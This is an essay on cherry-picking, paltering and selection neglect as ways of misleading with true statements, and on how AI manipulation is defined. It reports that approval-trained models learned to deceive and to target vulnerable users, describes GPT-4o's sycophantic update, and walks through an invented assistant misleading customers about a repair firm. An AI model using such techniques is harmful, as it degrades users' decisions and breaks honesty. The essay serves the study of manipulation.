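# Selective presentation of true information and the exploitation of cognitive biases

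## What counts as exploiting a bias, and why true statements are a hard case

Selective presentation means influencing someone by choosing which true things to tell them, in what order and with what emphasis. It is an old and common practice that doesn't require lying. For example, a man selling his car mentions the new tyres but not the faulty gearbox, or an estate agent schedules a viewing for when the noisy neighbours are at work.

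In such cases, the listener is the person or AI model whose belief the message changes. The full record is all the relevant evidence the speaker holds, reported or not. The selection policy is the rule the speaker uses to decide which true things to report. The car seller's rule is something like "mention whatever helps the sale", and a buyer who knew that would infer much less about the car from the seller's mention of the tyres.

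Selective presentation is a test case for one AI safety proposal on how to tell acceptable AI influence from unacceptable. Under this proposal, an AI system informs people when it changes their minds by giving them true and relevant reasons, and exploits them when it does so through a predictable error of judgment. Such bias exploitation counts as illegitimate even if nothing bad comes of it. True statements are much harder to classify under this proposal than lies and threats.

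### How researchers draw the line

The fullest published account of the difference between rational persuasion and manipulation by AI is in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. Both are forms of persuasion, which the paper defines as any influence on a belief or action that a person could in theory resist. An AI output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making or their autonomy in making the decision.

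Under that definition, a message can manipulate by misrepresenting something or by exploiting a bias. Misrepresentation is easier to check, but a message made up entirely of true sentences can often avoid it, at least if the word is read narrowly. Whether such a message is manipulative then depends mostly on whether it exploits a bias.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, use the same scheme for DeepMind's later experiments and make it slightly more precise. They write that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence presented survives the person's own scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason.

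Other definitions focus on awareness. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as honest argument that leaves people authentically endorsing what they now believe. It adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice. Definitions based on awareness cover slightly different cases from those based on bias, since a shopper can know that a salesman is trying to influence them and still overrate his best story.

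Developers have adopted the bias version in the rules they write for their models. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, permits evidence, demonstrations, well-reasoned arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It forbids persuasion techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". A value statement in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) makes almost the same distinction.

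### Why approval is a worrying thing to train on

Most chat assistants learn partly from human approval, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The data record which answer people picked but not why, so they don't distinguish an answer picked because it was right from one picked because it was flattering.

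*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concluded that this kind of training probably gives a system an incentive to win approval by any means available, unless something constrains its behaviour. The evidence since then mostly supports this. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that manipulation and deception emerged reliably. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everybody else.

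A milder case reached the public on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update "aimed to please the user" by flattering people, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company had been using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape the model's behaviour, and it acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the update relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

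People can rate a more accurate assistant lower than a less accurate one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini several sets of instructions and had about 400 people either discuss policy with it or get its comments on their emails. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept disputing the model's answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a plain version with no special instructions and 8.7% for one told to agree with the user. Yet participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the plain one. They didn't rate the flattering versions higher than the plain one, so approval doesn't simply rise with flattery. But a developer who trained on these ratings would still be training away from the most accurate version.

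Bengio and colleagues warn that rewarding truth can backfire by rewarding deceptive outputs that are subtler and harder to detect. If developers penalise false statements but still reward approval, the easiest way for a model to satisfy both demands is to select true statements that are likely to win approval.

Judging messages by their results is also difficult because, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out, the harm from a message depends heavily on who receives it. Advice to track calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and hurt another who is already underweight. A developer can't foresee all of these effects, but can examine how a model tries to change people's minds before releasing it. A criterion about process is therefore appealing, because it covers more than whether each claim is true and doesn't require predicting how a message will affect every user.

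### The errors in question

El-Sayed and colleagues adopt a definition of cognitive biases as "systematic and predictable errors in judgement that result from reliance on heuristics", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Judging wine by its price, for example, often works, but when it fails, it tends to make expensive bottles seem better than they are. Speakers can exploit such errors, unlike random mistakes, because they can predict which way people will err.

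Availability bias is the tendency to judge something as more common or more likely because examples come to mind easily. In the week after a widely reported plane crash, some people drive where they would normally fly, although driving is more dangerous. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of AI agents that argued covertly with people in a live discussion, describes the general pattern as vivid cases overriding base rates (how often things happen overall).

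Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or trust evidence more when it fits what one already believes. A parent convinced that sugar makes children wild remembers the rowdy birthday parties and forgets the afternoons when the children ate ice cream and stayed calm.

Selective speakers often depend on selection neglect, the error of treating the evidence someone reports as a fair sample of the full record. For example, a diner reads three glowing reviews in a restaurant's window and assumes they reflect the general opinion of the place, without considering that the restaurant chose which reviews to display.

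True statements can set off any of these errors. The same true sentence about a plane crash can frighten one reader and lead another to look up the accident statistics. This complicates an assumption Kong (2025) proposes in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, that manipulation depends on fast, automatic thinking while rational persuasion relies on slow, deliberate thinking.

### Twenty repair jobs

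In an invented example, an AI assistant answers customers' questions about local tradespeople and is rewarded for customer approval. Customers rate each conversation when it ends, before any repair is done. One customer asks whether to hire a repair firm. The assistant has the firm's full record of 20 jobs, of which 6 succeeded. Most people who saw that record would look for another firm. Here are four ways the assistant might answer.

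- It reports five successes and nothing else.
- When the customer asks about recent failures, it replies that the last three jobs worked.
- It discloses all 20 results but opens with one vivid success, a flooded kitchen that the firm had dry by nightfall.
- It picks the facts that suit what the customer already hopes.

Reporting only the five successes is cherry-picking, which means giving true evidence because it points one way and leaving out evidence that points the other way. It works on a customer who falls into selection neglect, taking the five reported jobs as typical of the firm. We can calculate how far such a customer's belief should move and how far it does.

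The reply about the last three jobs is paltering, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. The customer asked about failures and inferred from the answer that there hadn't been any lately, though the assistant never said so. An inference like this, which goes beyond the literal meaning of the words, is called an implicature.

Opening with the flooded kitchen is salience manipulation, which gives some true facts more weight through order, vividness, repetition or placement. It relies on availability bias. This answer is in one way the strangest of the four, because it leaves nothing out. A customer who read all 20 results with equal care would know what the assistant's file contains.

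An assistant that chooses facts to suit the customer's hopes relies on confirmation bias, and its choice of facts varies with the listener. If a customer hopes the cheap firm nearby is good enough, the assistant describes the firm's successes, but it might use the same file to describe the failures to someone who already distrusts the firm.

### Where published rules put these answers

Existing schemes disagree about what to call this. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a feature that can contribute to harmful persuasion. They group it with changes to the "choice environment", meaning the way a speaker lays out options and information, and rate the whole group as an intermediate risk. They also note that rational persuasion can do harm when facts are missing, as when a person follows good advice to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic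 to an ingredient. The customer is also missing facts, but the assistant has them in its file.

Anthropic lists technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implicature under deception, and lists manipulation separately. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, groups concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints with psychological manipulation, as ways of steering a user toward an agenda. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in conversation, classifies concealing facts as a form of cognitive manipulation.

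*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, classes some strategies that exploit cognitive biases as aligned. The researchers trained small language models to play the prosecutor in historical cases from London's Old Bailey, and rewarded them for moving a simulated juror toward conviction. Against a stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The researchers then tried penalising 11 strategies they class as misaligned, including false information and misrepresentation. The 31 strategies they class as aligned include framing, anchoring (using the first piece of information as a reference point) and presenting information that confirms existing beliefs, which their taxonomy calls "Confirmation Bias". Their basic instructions told the prosecutor to reveal whatever evidence most raised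 the chance of conviction, and to be honest about it. That is defensible in a courtroom, where prosecutors are supposed to be one-sided and a defence lawyer answers them, but a customer talking to an assistant has no one to argue the other side.

DeepMind's experiments did not measure the selective use of true information. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the policy conversations, they counted eight kinds of manipulative cue in the model's replies, such as appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency, but did not include cherry-picking. All participants got one-sided information, including the control group, who read cards that favoured one option.

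The policy results are still suggestive. When the model was given only a goal to argue for, 8.8% of its replies contained a cue, compared with 30.3% when it was told to use the cues. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' beliefs or actions, and both outperformed the cards on most measures. The number of cues was therefore a poor guide to how much the model influenced people. One-sided argument is a plausible explanation, but the results can't establish this because no participant got a balanced account.

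Any of these schemes would have to handle cases like the repair firm. Every sentence in the assistant's answer is true, and the customer learns something about the firm from it. But the answer still misleads the customer, through an error of judgment that anyone familiar with the bias could have predicted. Under the proposed criterion, the answer both informs, because it gives true and relevant reasons, and exploits, because it changes the customer's mind through a bias.

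## Cherry-picking: reporting only the evidence that points one way

When the assistant tells a customer about five successful repairs, how much they should raise the customer's opinion of the firm depends on how the assistant chose them. Five jobs drawn at random from the file would be strong evidence for the firm if all of them were successful, but five jobs picked because they were successful are weak evidence, since even a bad firm that has done 20 jobs usually has five that went well.

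Writers on the forum LessWrong call this filtered evidence. The forum's *Filtered Evidence* page defines it as evidence "selected for the fact that it supports (or opposes) a hypothesis", and adds that it can be highly misleading but still useful. Two essays on the forum use coins to show how much a listener can learn from it.

### Three heads out of ten flips

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. By law, the arguer can't say anything false but can leave things out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. Every sign the arguer mentions is valid evidence, so if there are enough signs to choose from, a buyer who just adds them up will come to believe whatever the arguer wants.

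But the buyer also learns that this arguer chose to mention the stamp's colour. The buyer should ask how often such an arguer would mention a blue stamp if the box held a diamond, and how often if the box were empty. An arguer who can find something nice to say about any box gives the buyer almost no reason to change their mind.

The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides $100,000. The host then opens door 2 and reveals an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but the rule determines whether switching to door 3 helps. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, switching wins two times in three. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally good. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has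 already picked the money, switching always loses.

Davis (2019) gives a numerical version of another of Yudkowsky's examples in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. A coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Each head is twice as likely from the heads-biased coin as from the tails-biased one.

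Suppose the reporter had chosen those three flips in advance and would have reported them however they landed. Each head then doubles the odds in favour of the heads-biased coin, bringing them to 8 to 1, so the listener should give that coin a probability of 0.89. Now suppose the reporter mentions every head and no tails. The other seven flips must have been tails, and each tail halves the odds, so they fall to 1 to 16, a probability of 0.06.

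The same report can support a different conclusion if the reporter follows a different rule. A reporter might name three heads, picked at random, whenever ten flips produce at least three. The heads-biased coin does this 99.7% of the time and the tails-biased coin 70.1% of the time, so the odds favor the heads-biased coin by only 1.42 to 1, a probability of 0.59.

Davis concludes that selective reports never mislead a Bayesian (someone who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability) who knows the reporter's rule for choosing what to report, but can badly mislead one who is wrong about that rule. With enough coin flips to choose from, a reporter can make a listener who wrongly trusts them believe anything. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will still land tails about 100 times in 10,000 flips, and a reporter can use those true examples to argue that it nearly always lands tails.

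This is why Davis writes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". If a reporter openly mentions every head and nothing else, the listener can infer that the unmentioned flips were tails.

Yudkowsky also warns against using the idea to dismiss every unwelcome argument. If someone already knows a debate well, an opponent's selectiveness gives them no reason to expect undiscovered evidence for their own side, and the opponent's facts still count. Selective evidence is most dangerous to someone hearing about a question for the first time and from only one side, like the customer asking about the repair firm.

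### What five successes are worth

Suppose a good repair firm succeeds in 70% of its jobs and a bad one in 30%, and a customer initially thinks a firm is equally likely to be good or bad. Each success is then 7/3 times as likely to come from a good firm as from a bad one.

A customer who takes the five reported successes as a fair sample multiplies the odds that the firm is good by 7/3 for each one. Since (7/3)<sup>5</sup> is about 69, the customer ends up with odds of about 69 to 1, or a probability of 0.986.

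A second customer knows that the assistant reports five successes whenever the file holds at least five, and so considers how often each kind of firm would have such a file. A good firm with 20 jobs practically always would. A bad firm averages six successes and has at least five with probability 0.7625. The odds that the firm is good are therefore 1 to 0.7625, or about 1.31 to 1, so the report raises this customer's probability that the firm is good only from 0.5 to 0.567.

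The full record has 6 successes and 14 failures. Each success cancels one failure, which leaves eight failures. Someone who read the full record would therefore put the odds that the firm is good at (3/7)<sup>8</sup>, or about 1 to 879, which is a probability of about 0.001.

The belief gap is the difference between what a customer believes after the selected message and what they would believe after the full record. For the first customer, it is 0.985. Knowing the assistant's rule removes less than half of this gap. The second customer, who knows the rule, reasons correctly but is still at 0.567, when the full record would put them at 0.001. So Davis's claim that a Bayesian who knows the rule is never misled is true in a limited sense. Such a listener draws the right conclusion from what they have heard, but the speaker still decides how much they hear. Economists study how a speaker can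 profit from this under the name Bayesian persuasion.

The right answer also depends on how many jobs are in the file. If the firm had done only five jobs, five successes would be the full record and 0.986 would be correct. With ten jobs in the file, a customer who knew the rule should believe 0.864. With 50, they should stay at 0.5, because practically every bad firm would have five successes to show. A customer who knows the rule but has no idea how many jobs the firm has done can't correct properly for it.

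The assistant would have done less damage if it were known to report every success. It would then have mentioned all six, and a customer who knew there were 20 jobs could have worked out that 14 failed. By stopping at five, the assistant conceals how many jobs succeeded.

### Why silence should give the speaker away

The second customer could also ask about the other 15 jobs and, if the assistant won't say, assume the worst. Economists showed in 1981 that if listeners always do this, speakers end up disclosing everything, a result called unraveling.

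Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more he sells. He may conceal any of the data but can't misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar result in the same year.

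Restaurant hygiene grades illustrate this process. Suppose that equal numbers of restaurants have each grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and that each can choose whether to display its grade. If none did, diners would assume the average, 3, so restaurants with a 4 or a 5 would gain by displaying theirs. The remaining restaurants would then average 2, so those with a 3 would also gain by displaying theirs. That would leave the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so the 2s would have a reason to display theirs too. Only the 1s would have nothing to gain, so diners could infer that a restaurant not displaying its grade has a 1.

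In the repair case it takes one step. A customer who knows there were 20 jobs hears about five successes and assumes the other 15 were failures, which gives a probability of 0.0002 that the firm is good. The assistant can raise that probability by mentioning the sixth success, because the customer then correctly assumes 14 failures.

Unraveling needs several conditions, though, and ordinary conversation often doesn't meet them.

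The listener has to know that the speaker has the evidence. If a restaurant might simply not have had its inspection yet, diners can't treat a missing grade as proof of a bad one. *Disclosure models* (Jiang, 2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, applies this to company managers. When investors accept that a silent manager may have no news, managers whose news is bad enough can withhold it, although investors remain sceptical. If half of all restaurants in the restaurant example have no grade yet, diners should rate a silent restaurant at about 2.57, and every restaurant with a 1 or a 2 is better off hiding its grade. A customer who asks an AI assistant about a tradesman is in much the same position as these diners, because they usually don't know whether the assistant has a file of 20 jobs or has found five reviews.

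Disclosure also has to take little money, time or attention. If displaying a grade costs a restaurant the equivalent of 0.6 of a grade, restaurants graded 2 stop displaying theirs, since they would gain only 0.5. In conversation, disclosure mostly takes time and attention. Few people want to hear about 20 boilers, and an assistant that mentions five jobs may be cherry-picking or may just be keeping its answer short. Milgrom has another version of the model in which the salesman does report the most favourable data and withhold the rest.

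The speaker must also be unable to lie. Milgrom suggests that product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws might ensure this. If restaurants could print any grade they liked, a 5 in the window would prove nothing and a blank window wouldn't stand out. An assistant that makes only true statements would satisfy this condition, but the customer has to know that it does.

The argument also assumes that the better the news, the more the speaker gains by sharing it. But according to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), which summarises two field studies, top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings don't disclose them either, while somewhat lower-rated ones do so to stand out from those below. A diner who assumed that every undisclosed rating was bad would therefore avoid some of the cleanest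 restaurants.

### Asking a second speaker

If one speaker won't give the whole story, a listener can look for another with the opposite motive. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on this. The prosecution and the defence between them have a reason to present all the evidence, and two biased lawyers are easier to find than one unbiased investigator. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has two sides, such as which of two boxes holds the diamond, but much worse when it has many.

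Asking more people also works if selective reporting is an individual fault. A reporter who favours heads will disagree with everyone else, and listeners can discount that person's reports. Asking more people stops working when everyone selects in the same direction, which can happen without bad intent.

Davis models this with two political factions, the Blues and the Greens. A third of all facts seem to help the Blues, a third seem to help the Greens, and a third help neither. In a Green city, people start punishing anyone who mentions more than one blue fact for every three green ones. Honest residents who want to stay out of trouble say only true things but stay within that limit.

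Davis then supposes that a decision depends on nine facts, three of each kind, and scores the public discussion by its entropy, a measure of how evenly it covers them. Perfectly even coverage scores log<sub>2</sub> 9, or 3.17. Green partisans, who never mention a blue fact, score log<sub>2</sub> 6, or 2.58. The cautious honest residents score 3.03. Each of them can safely mention only one blue fact, but they don't all choose the same one, so all three come up, each a third as often as each of the other facts.

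This measure makes the loss look smaller than it is. As one reader objected in the comments, hiding three facts that all point the same way isn't equivalent to having three fewer facts. Entropy measures how many facts people hear but doesn't account for which way the missing ones point. Davis also admits that the assumptions are made up. Neither problem undermines the point about correlated selection, which applies to the repair firm. Customers who ask the same assistant and then compare notes may find that it told them all about the same five jobs, and take the agreement as confirmation.

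### What people do about evidence they can't see

Unraveling also depends on listeners being sceptical enough, and experiments suggest that many aren't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information before a receiver acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, whereas full unraveling would have led them to disclose nearly everything. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the withheld information, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

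Jin and colleagues asked the senders how they expected receivers to act. The senders' expectations were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. This is close to what bias exploitation requires, since the senders could predict the receivers' error and acted on their prediction.

A receiver in this game might go wrong by misjudging the sender's motives. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) removed that possibility by having a computer select the evidence by a rule that everybody knew. The computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. Participants at the University of Bonn had to estimate the average of the six and could earn up to €18 for accuracy. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess,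 adding others if necessary so that they saw at least three more. Participants had to answer questions about how this worked correctly before they could begin.

The 74 people in the main group had to infer the missing numbers from the rule. A control group of 38 saw the same numbers plus a stand-in for each missing one. The stand-in was 70 (the average of the low numbers) if the missing number was below 100, and 130 (the average of the high numbers) if it was above. Both groups therefore had the same information, and the only difference was that the main group had to remember that some numbers weren't on the screen.

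In one task, participants who had guessed "above 100" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the overall average was 110. Averaging only the visible numbers would give 130. The median answer was 110 in the control group and 120 in the main group.

Enke measures this on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the missing numbers and 1 means ignoring them. The answer of 120 scores 0.5. Across all eight tasks, having to infer the missing numbers raised neglect by between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the statistical method. It also lowered expected earnings from the estimates, which were €6.33 in the main group and €10.32 in the control group.

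Few people consistently made a partial correction. Enke classified participants in the main group and two variants of it by the approach that best fitted their answers. For 60% of them, that approach was either correcting fully or ignoring the missing numbers entirely. Among the roughly half who were reasonably consistent from task to task, the figure was 87%. If customers are like this, the same five successes would leave some of them close to 0.567 and others close to 0.986, with few close to the average.

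Difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain much of the neglect. When Enke asked directly for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it, almost 80% of participants got it right. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown also cut the median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30. The hint wouldn't have helped much if participants had been unable to do the correction.

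Enke's explanation is that the missing numbers never come to mind. Two further experiments support it. In one, the computer hid numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for and the best guess for each hidden number was 100. Many people still averaged only the numbers they could see. In the other, every missing number in the tasks Enke analysed was certain to be 70, and only the visible numbers varied. One group saw only 130s, while another saw awkward values such as 104 and 148. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 higher with the awkward values, although the missing numbers were just as easy to work out. Adding up awkward numbers seems to have left people with less attention for the missing ones. An assistant that describes its five successes in great detail might have the same effect on a customer, though these experiments didn't test that.

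In Enke's study, participants who first did six practice tasks, and learned the right answer and their earnings after each pair, showed no less neglect afterwards. Jin and colleagues are more hopeful about repeated feedback. Six tasks may be too few, or it may be easier to learn about people who hide things than about a computer that does. Even if repeated feedback helps, a customer who hires a bad repair firm gets feedback only once.

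In a newer experiment, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024, *Everyday Econometricians*) found the same error where the selection came from other people's decisions. Participants showed strong selection neglect in an investment game in which they could learn from others' outcomes. The neglect was worse when the other players were more sophisticated, probably because skilled investors take on only the promising projects, so their visible results make investing in general look better than it is.

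These tasks are all artificial, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a real conversation. Enke expects people to find it harder to correct for selection outside the laboratory, because the experiment was deliberately simple and real selection rules are seldom public. But people know that salesmen want to sell them something, and may be more suspicious of them than of a computer showing numbers.

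### When the neglect counts as a bias

Participants in Enke's main group made an error that fits El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of a cognitive bias. The error was systematic, since their estimates moved toward the numbers they could see. It came from a shortcut, averaging the visible numbers, and most of them had the knowledge to do better. The participants also knew the selection rule, so the error was not due to a lack of information.

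Customers of an AI assistant usually don't know the rule it uses to pick jobs. Suppose a customer is certain that the assistant picks them at random, perhaps because the company's website says so. That customer reasons correctly from a false premise and reaches 0.986. The assistant has exploited the customer's trust, but it's hard to find a bias in the customer's reasoning.

However, the customer has to be very sure that the assistant picked at random. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that it picked five jobs at random and a 10% chance that it reports five successes whenever it can. After hearing about five successes, their belief in the firm should then be only 0.76. A random pick from most files is unlikely to produce five successes, while a cherry-picking assistant reports five nearly every time. The report should therefore raise the customer's suspicion of cherry-picking from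 10% to 53%. Even a customer who starts with a 1% suspicion should end up with a belief in the firm of 0.95.

The right answer depends heavily on how much the customer suspects at first, and reasonable people can differ about that. An essay in Phenomenal World argues that some evidence is ambiguous, meaning that even rational people find it hard to know how to react to it. For example, a friend flips a coin and says with a slight grin, "You might want to think about heads." The grin could be a hint, a trick, or a double bluff by a friend who expects the listener to suspect a trick, so the listener has no obvious probability to assign to heads.

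Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that even an ideal reasoner can't solve the problem. The listener in the coin and repair examples considers only two or three possible rules, but a fully open-minded listener would consider every rule that a computer program could follow. Demski showed that such a listener can't believe that the speaker is honest, have logically consistent beliefs, and be simulable by a computer all at once.

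The conflict appears if a speaker recites, one after another, all the statements that are provable in arithmetic. A consistent listener who supposes that they are facing this honest speaker must already believe everything the speaker will ever say and disbelieve everything that contradicts it. Those beliefs would let the listener tell any provable statement from any disprovable one, but logicians have proved that no computer program can do that for every statement. In practice, the listener must therefore consider fewer rules or tolerate some inconsistency. In the worst case, to know why a speaker said one thing, a listener would have to know everything the speaker will say in the future.

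Demski's argument makes it unreasonable to call every departure from the perfect answer a bias, since no real listener can reach that answer in general. But this is no excuse for ignoring selection altogether, because the impossibility comes from considering all computable rules at once, and a customer dealing with a repair firm can do well by considering two. Ideal reasoning runs into similar trouble whenever a reasoner has to consider every possible program, whether or not the evidence is filtered.

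Whether selection neglect counts as a bias should therefore depend on what the listener had reason to suspect. A customer who knows that the assistant is rewarded for customer approval, and still takes five successes as a fair sample, is making the error that Enke measured. A customer who has been assured that the sample is random, and has no reason to doubt it, is making a reasonable inference from a false assurance. Many real customers are probably in between, with a vague idea that the assistant might be selective, which they don't think of when they hear about the five repairs. Enke's hint suggests a practical test for them. If reminding them that there are other jobs in the file, which they already knew, lowers their confidence, then their earlier confidence was partly due to neglect.

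## Paltering: true answers that imply something false

When the repair customer asked about recent failures, the assistant truthfully replied that the last three jobs had worked, which implied that there had been none. But the assistant had succeeded only six times in all, so at least four of its last ten jobs had failed.

In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) use that uncommon word for acting misleadingly to name this kind of deception. They describe a full lie as one in which the speaker intends to deceive, says something literally false, and leaves the listener with a false belief. A palterer also intends to deceive and creates a false belief, but does so without saying anything false. For example, one of the two makes furniture. If a friend admires the workmanship of a shop-bought desk in his office and he says "thank you", the friend will think he built it.

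*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering from lying and silent omission. Its example is a used car that drives smoothly and started without trouble last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit, but twice in the last year wouldn't start and needed a mechanic. If a buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems, a seller who says it never has is lying, while one who responds by talking about the smooth ride and the cold morning is paltering. In silent omission, the buyer remarks that the car has probably never had mechanical problems, then changes the subject, and the seller doesn't correct the remark.

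Schauer and Zeckhauser use "paltering" more loosely, to include people who merely leave a false impression uncorrected, such as someone who shares a celebrity's name and enjoys the better treatment. The narrower meaning is more useful here because a palterer can mislead even a buyer who asks the right question, whereas a seller who stays silent depends on the buyer not asking.

A palterer also avoids the suspicion that silence can cause. House sellers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, usually fill in a questionnaire that asks whether the house has leaked recently. A seller whose roof still leaks could write that perhaps a cup of water seeped into the basement during a very rainy summer a few years ago. Schauer and Zeckhauser point out that a blank answer would make the buyer suspicious and a flat denial could lead to a lawsuit, but this answer avoids both. Unraveling works only if listeners notice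 that something is missing, and a palter makes them less likely to notice.

### How a true answer implies something false

Listeners routinely infer more from a sentence than its literal meaning. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher of language Grice (1975) explained this by proposing that people in a conversation normally expect each other to cooperate. He divided this expectation into rules he called maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs, avoid saying what they believe is false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear.

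In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open. But the remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought it was shut, so the driver infers that it is open, or at least may be, an inference called an implicature.

Grice saw that this makes deception possible. If a speaker openly refuses to cooperate, for instance by saying "my lips are sealed", the listener knows not to infer too much. But a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim may mislead people, sometimes by saying something true that implies something false.

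The customer's reasoning about the repair firm might go like this:

1. The assistant said that the last three jobs worked.
2. The question was about recent failures, so the assistant must consider this an answer to it.
3. The assistant has the firm's file and would have mentioned a recent failure if there had been one.
4. So there hasn't been one.

Every step is sensible if the assistant is cooperating. The third is also much more convincing because the assistant was answering a question. If it had volunteered the same sentence, the customer would have had less reason to think that it had looked for failures and found none.

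The implicature can change the customer's belief much more than the literal words do. Under the earlier assumptions about good and bad firms, three successes alone bring the odds that the firm is good to (7/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 0.93. If the customer takes the reply to mean that none of the last ten jobs failed, the odds become (7/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 4,784 to 1, a probability of 0.9998. Someone who read the full record would put the probability at 0.001.

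Even 0.93 is too high, because it involves some selection neglect by ignoring that the assistant chose how many jobs to mention. A suspicious customer could apply Grice's reasoning to an assistant that wanted to make the firm look good. Such an assistant would have said "the last four" if it could, so the fourth most recent job probably failed.

### Paltering in negotiations

Rogers and colleagues asked 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School how often they misled the other side. Of these, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, compared with 57% for silent omission and 21% for lying. About a third (32%) thought they were being honest when they paltered, and 5% thought so when they lied.

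One reason for caution about the survey is that other researchers have accused one of the paper's co-authors, Francesca Gino, of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Her collaborators have since reported who handled the data in their joint papers. According to Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, three of her four co-authors on the paltering paper say that she was involved in collecting data for the survey of executives but for none of the other studies. The fourth, Zeckhauser, answered "don't know" for all of them. Rogers has posted the survey data online. The experiments appear to be free of this problem, but the Many Co-Authors page lists no replications, so they still rest on one team's work.

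In one experiment, 550 people recruited online imagined selling the used car. Half of them could tell the truth or palter, and the other half could tell the truth or lie. A sale earned them a $1 bonus, and the researchers told them that their chance of a sale was 30% if they told the truth, 60% if they paltered and 80% if they lied. In the first group 71% chose to palter, but only 55% of the second group chose to lie, even though lying was more likely to earn the bonus. Participants rated the palter as more ethical than the lie, at 4.05 compared with 2.12 on a seven-point scale.

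Another experiment tested how well paltering works face to face. Eighty students each played the owner of a piece of land, and research assistants played the buyers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. The sellers knew that the buyer's firm built housing, and the researchers prompted them to ask whether it planned to use the land commercially. The firm did plan to, and some buyers admitted this, some lied, and some paltered with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." Each seller then wrote down the lowest price they would accept and guessed the buyer's plan, before learning the real plan and rating the buyer's honesty.

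| Buyer's answer | Lowest price sellers would accept | Sellers who guessed the commercial plan | Honesty rating after the truth came out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 92% | 6.0 |
| Palter | $46.5 million | 8% | 3.0 |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 3% | 2.3 |

Palters and lies didn't differ significantly on any of these measures. Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted honest buyers, palterers and liars about equally.

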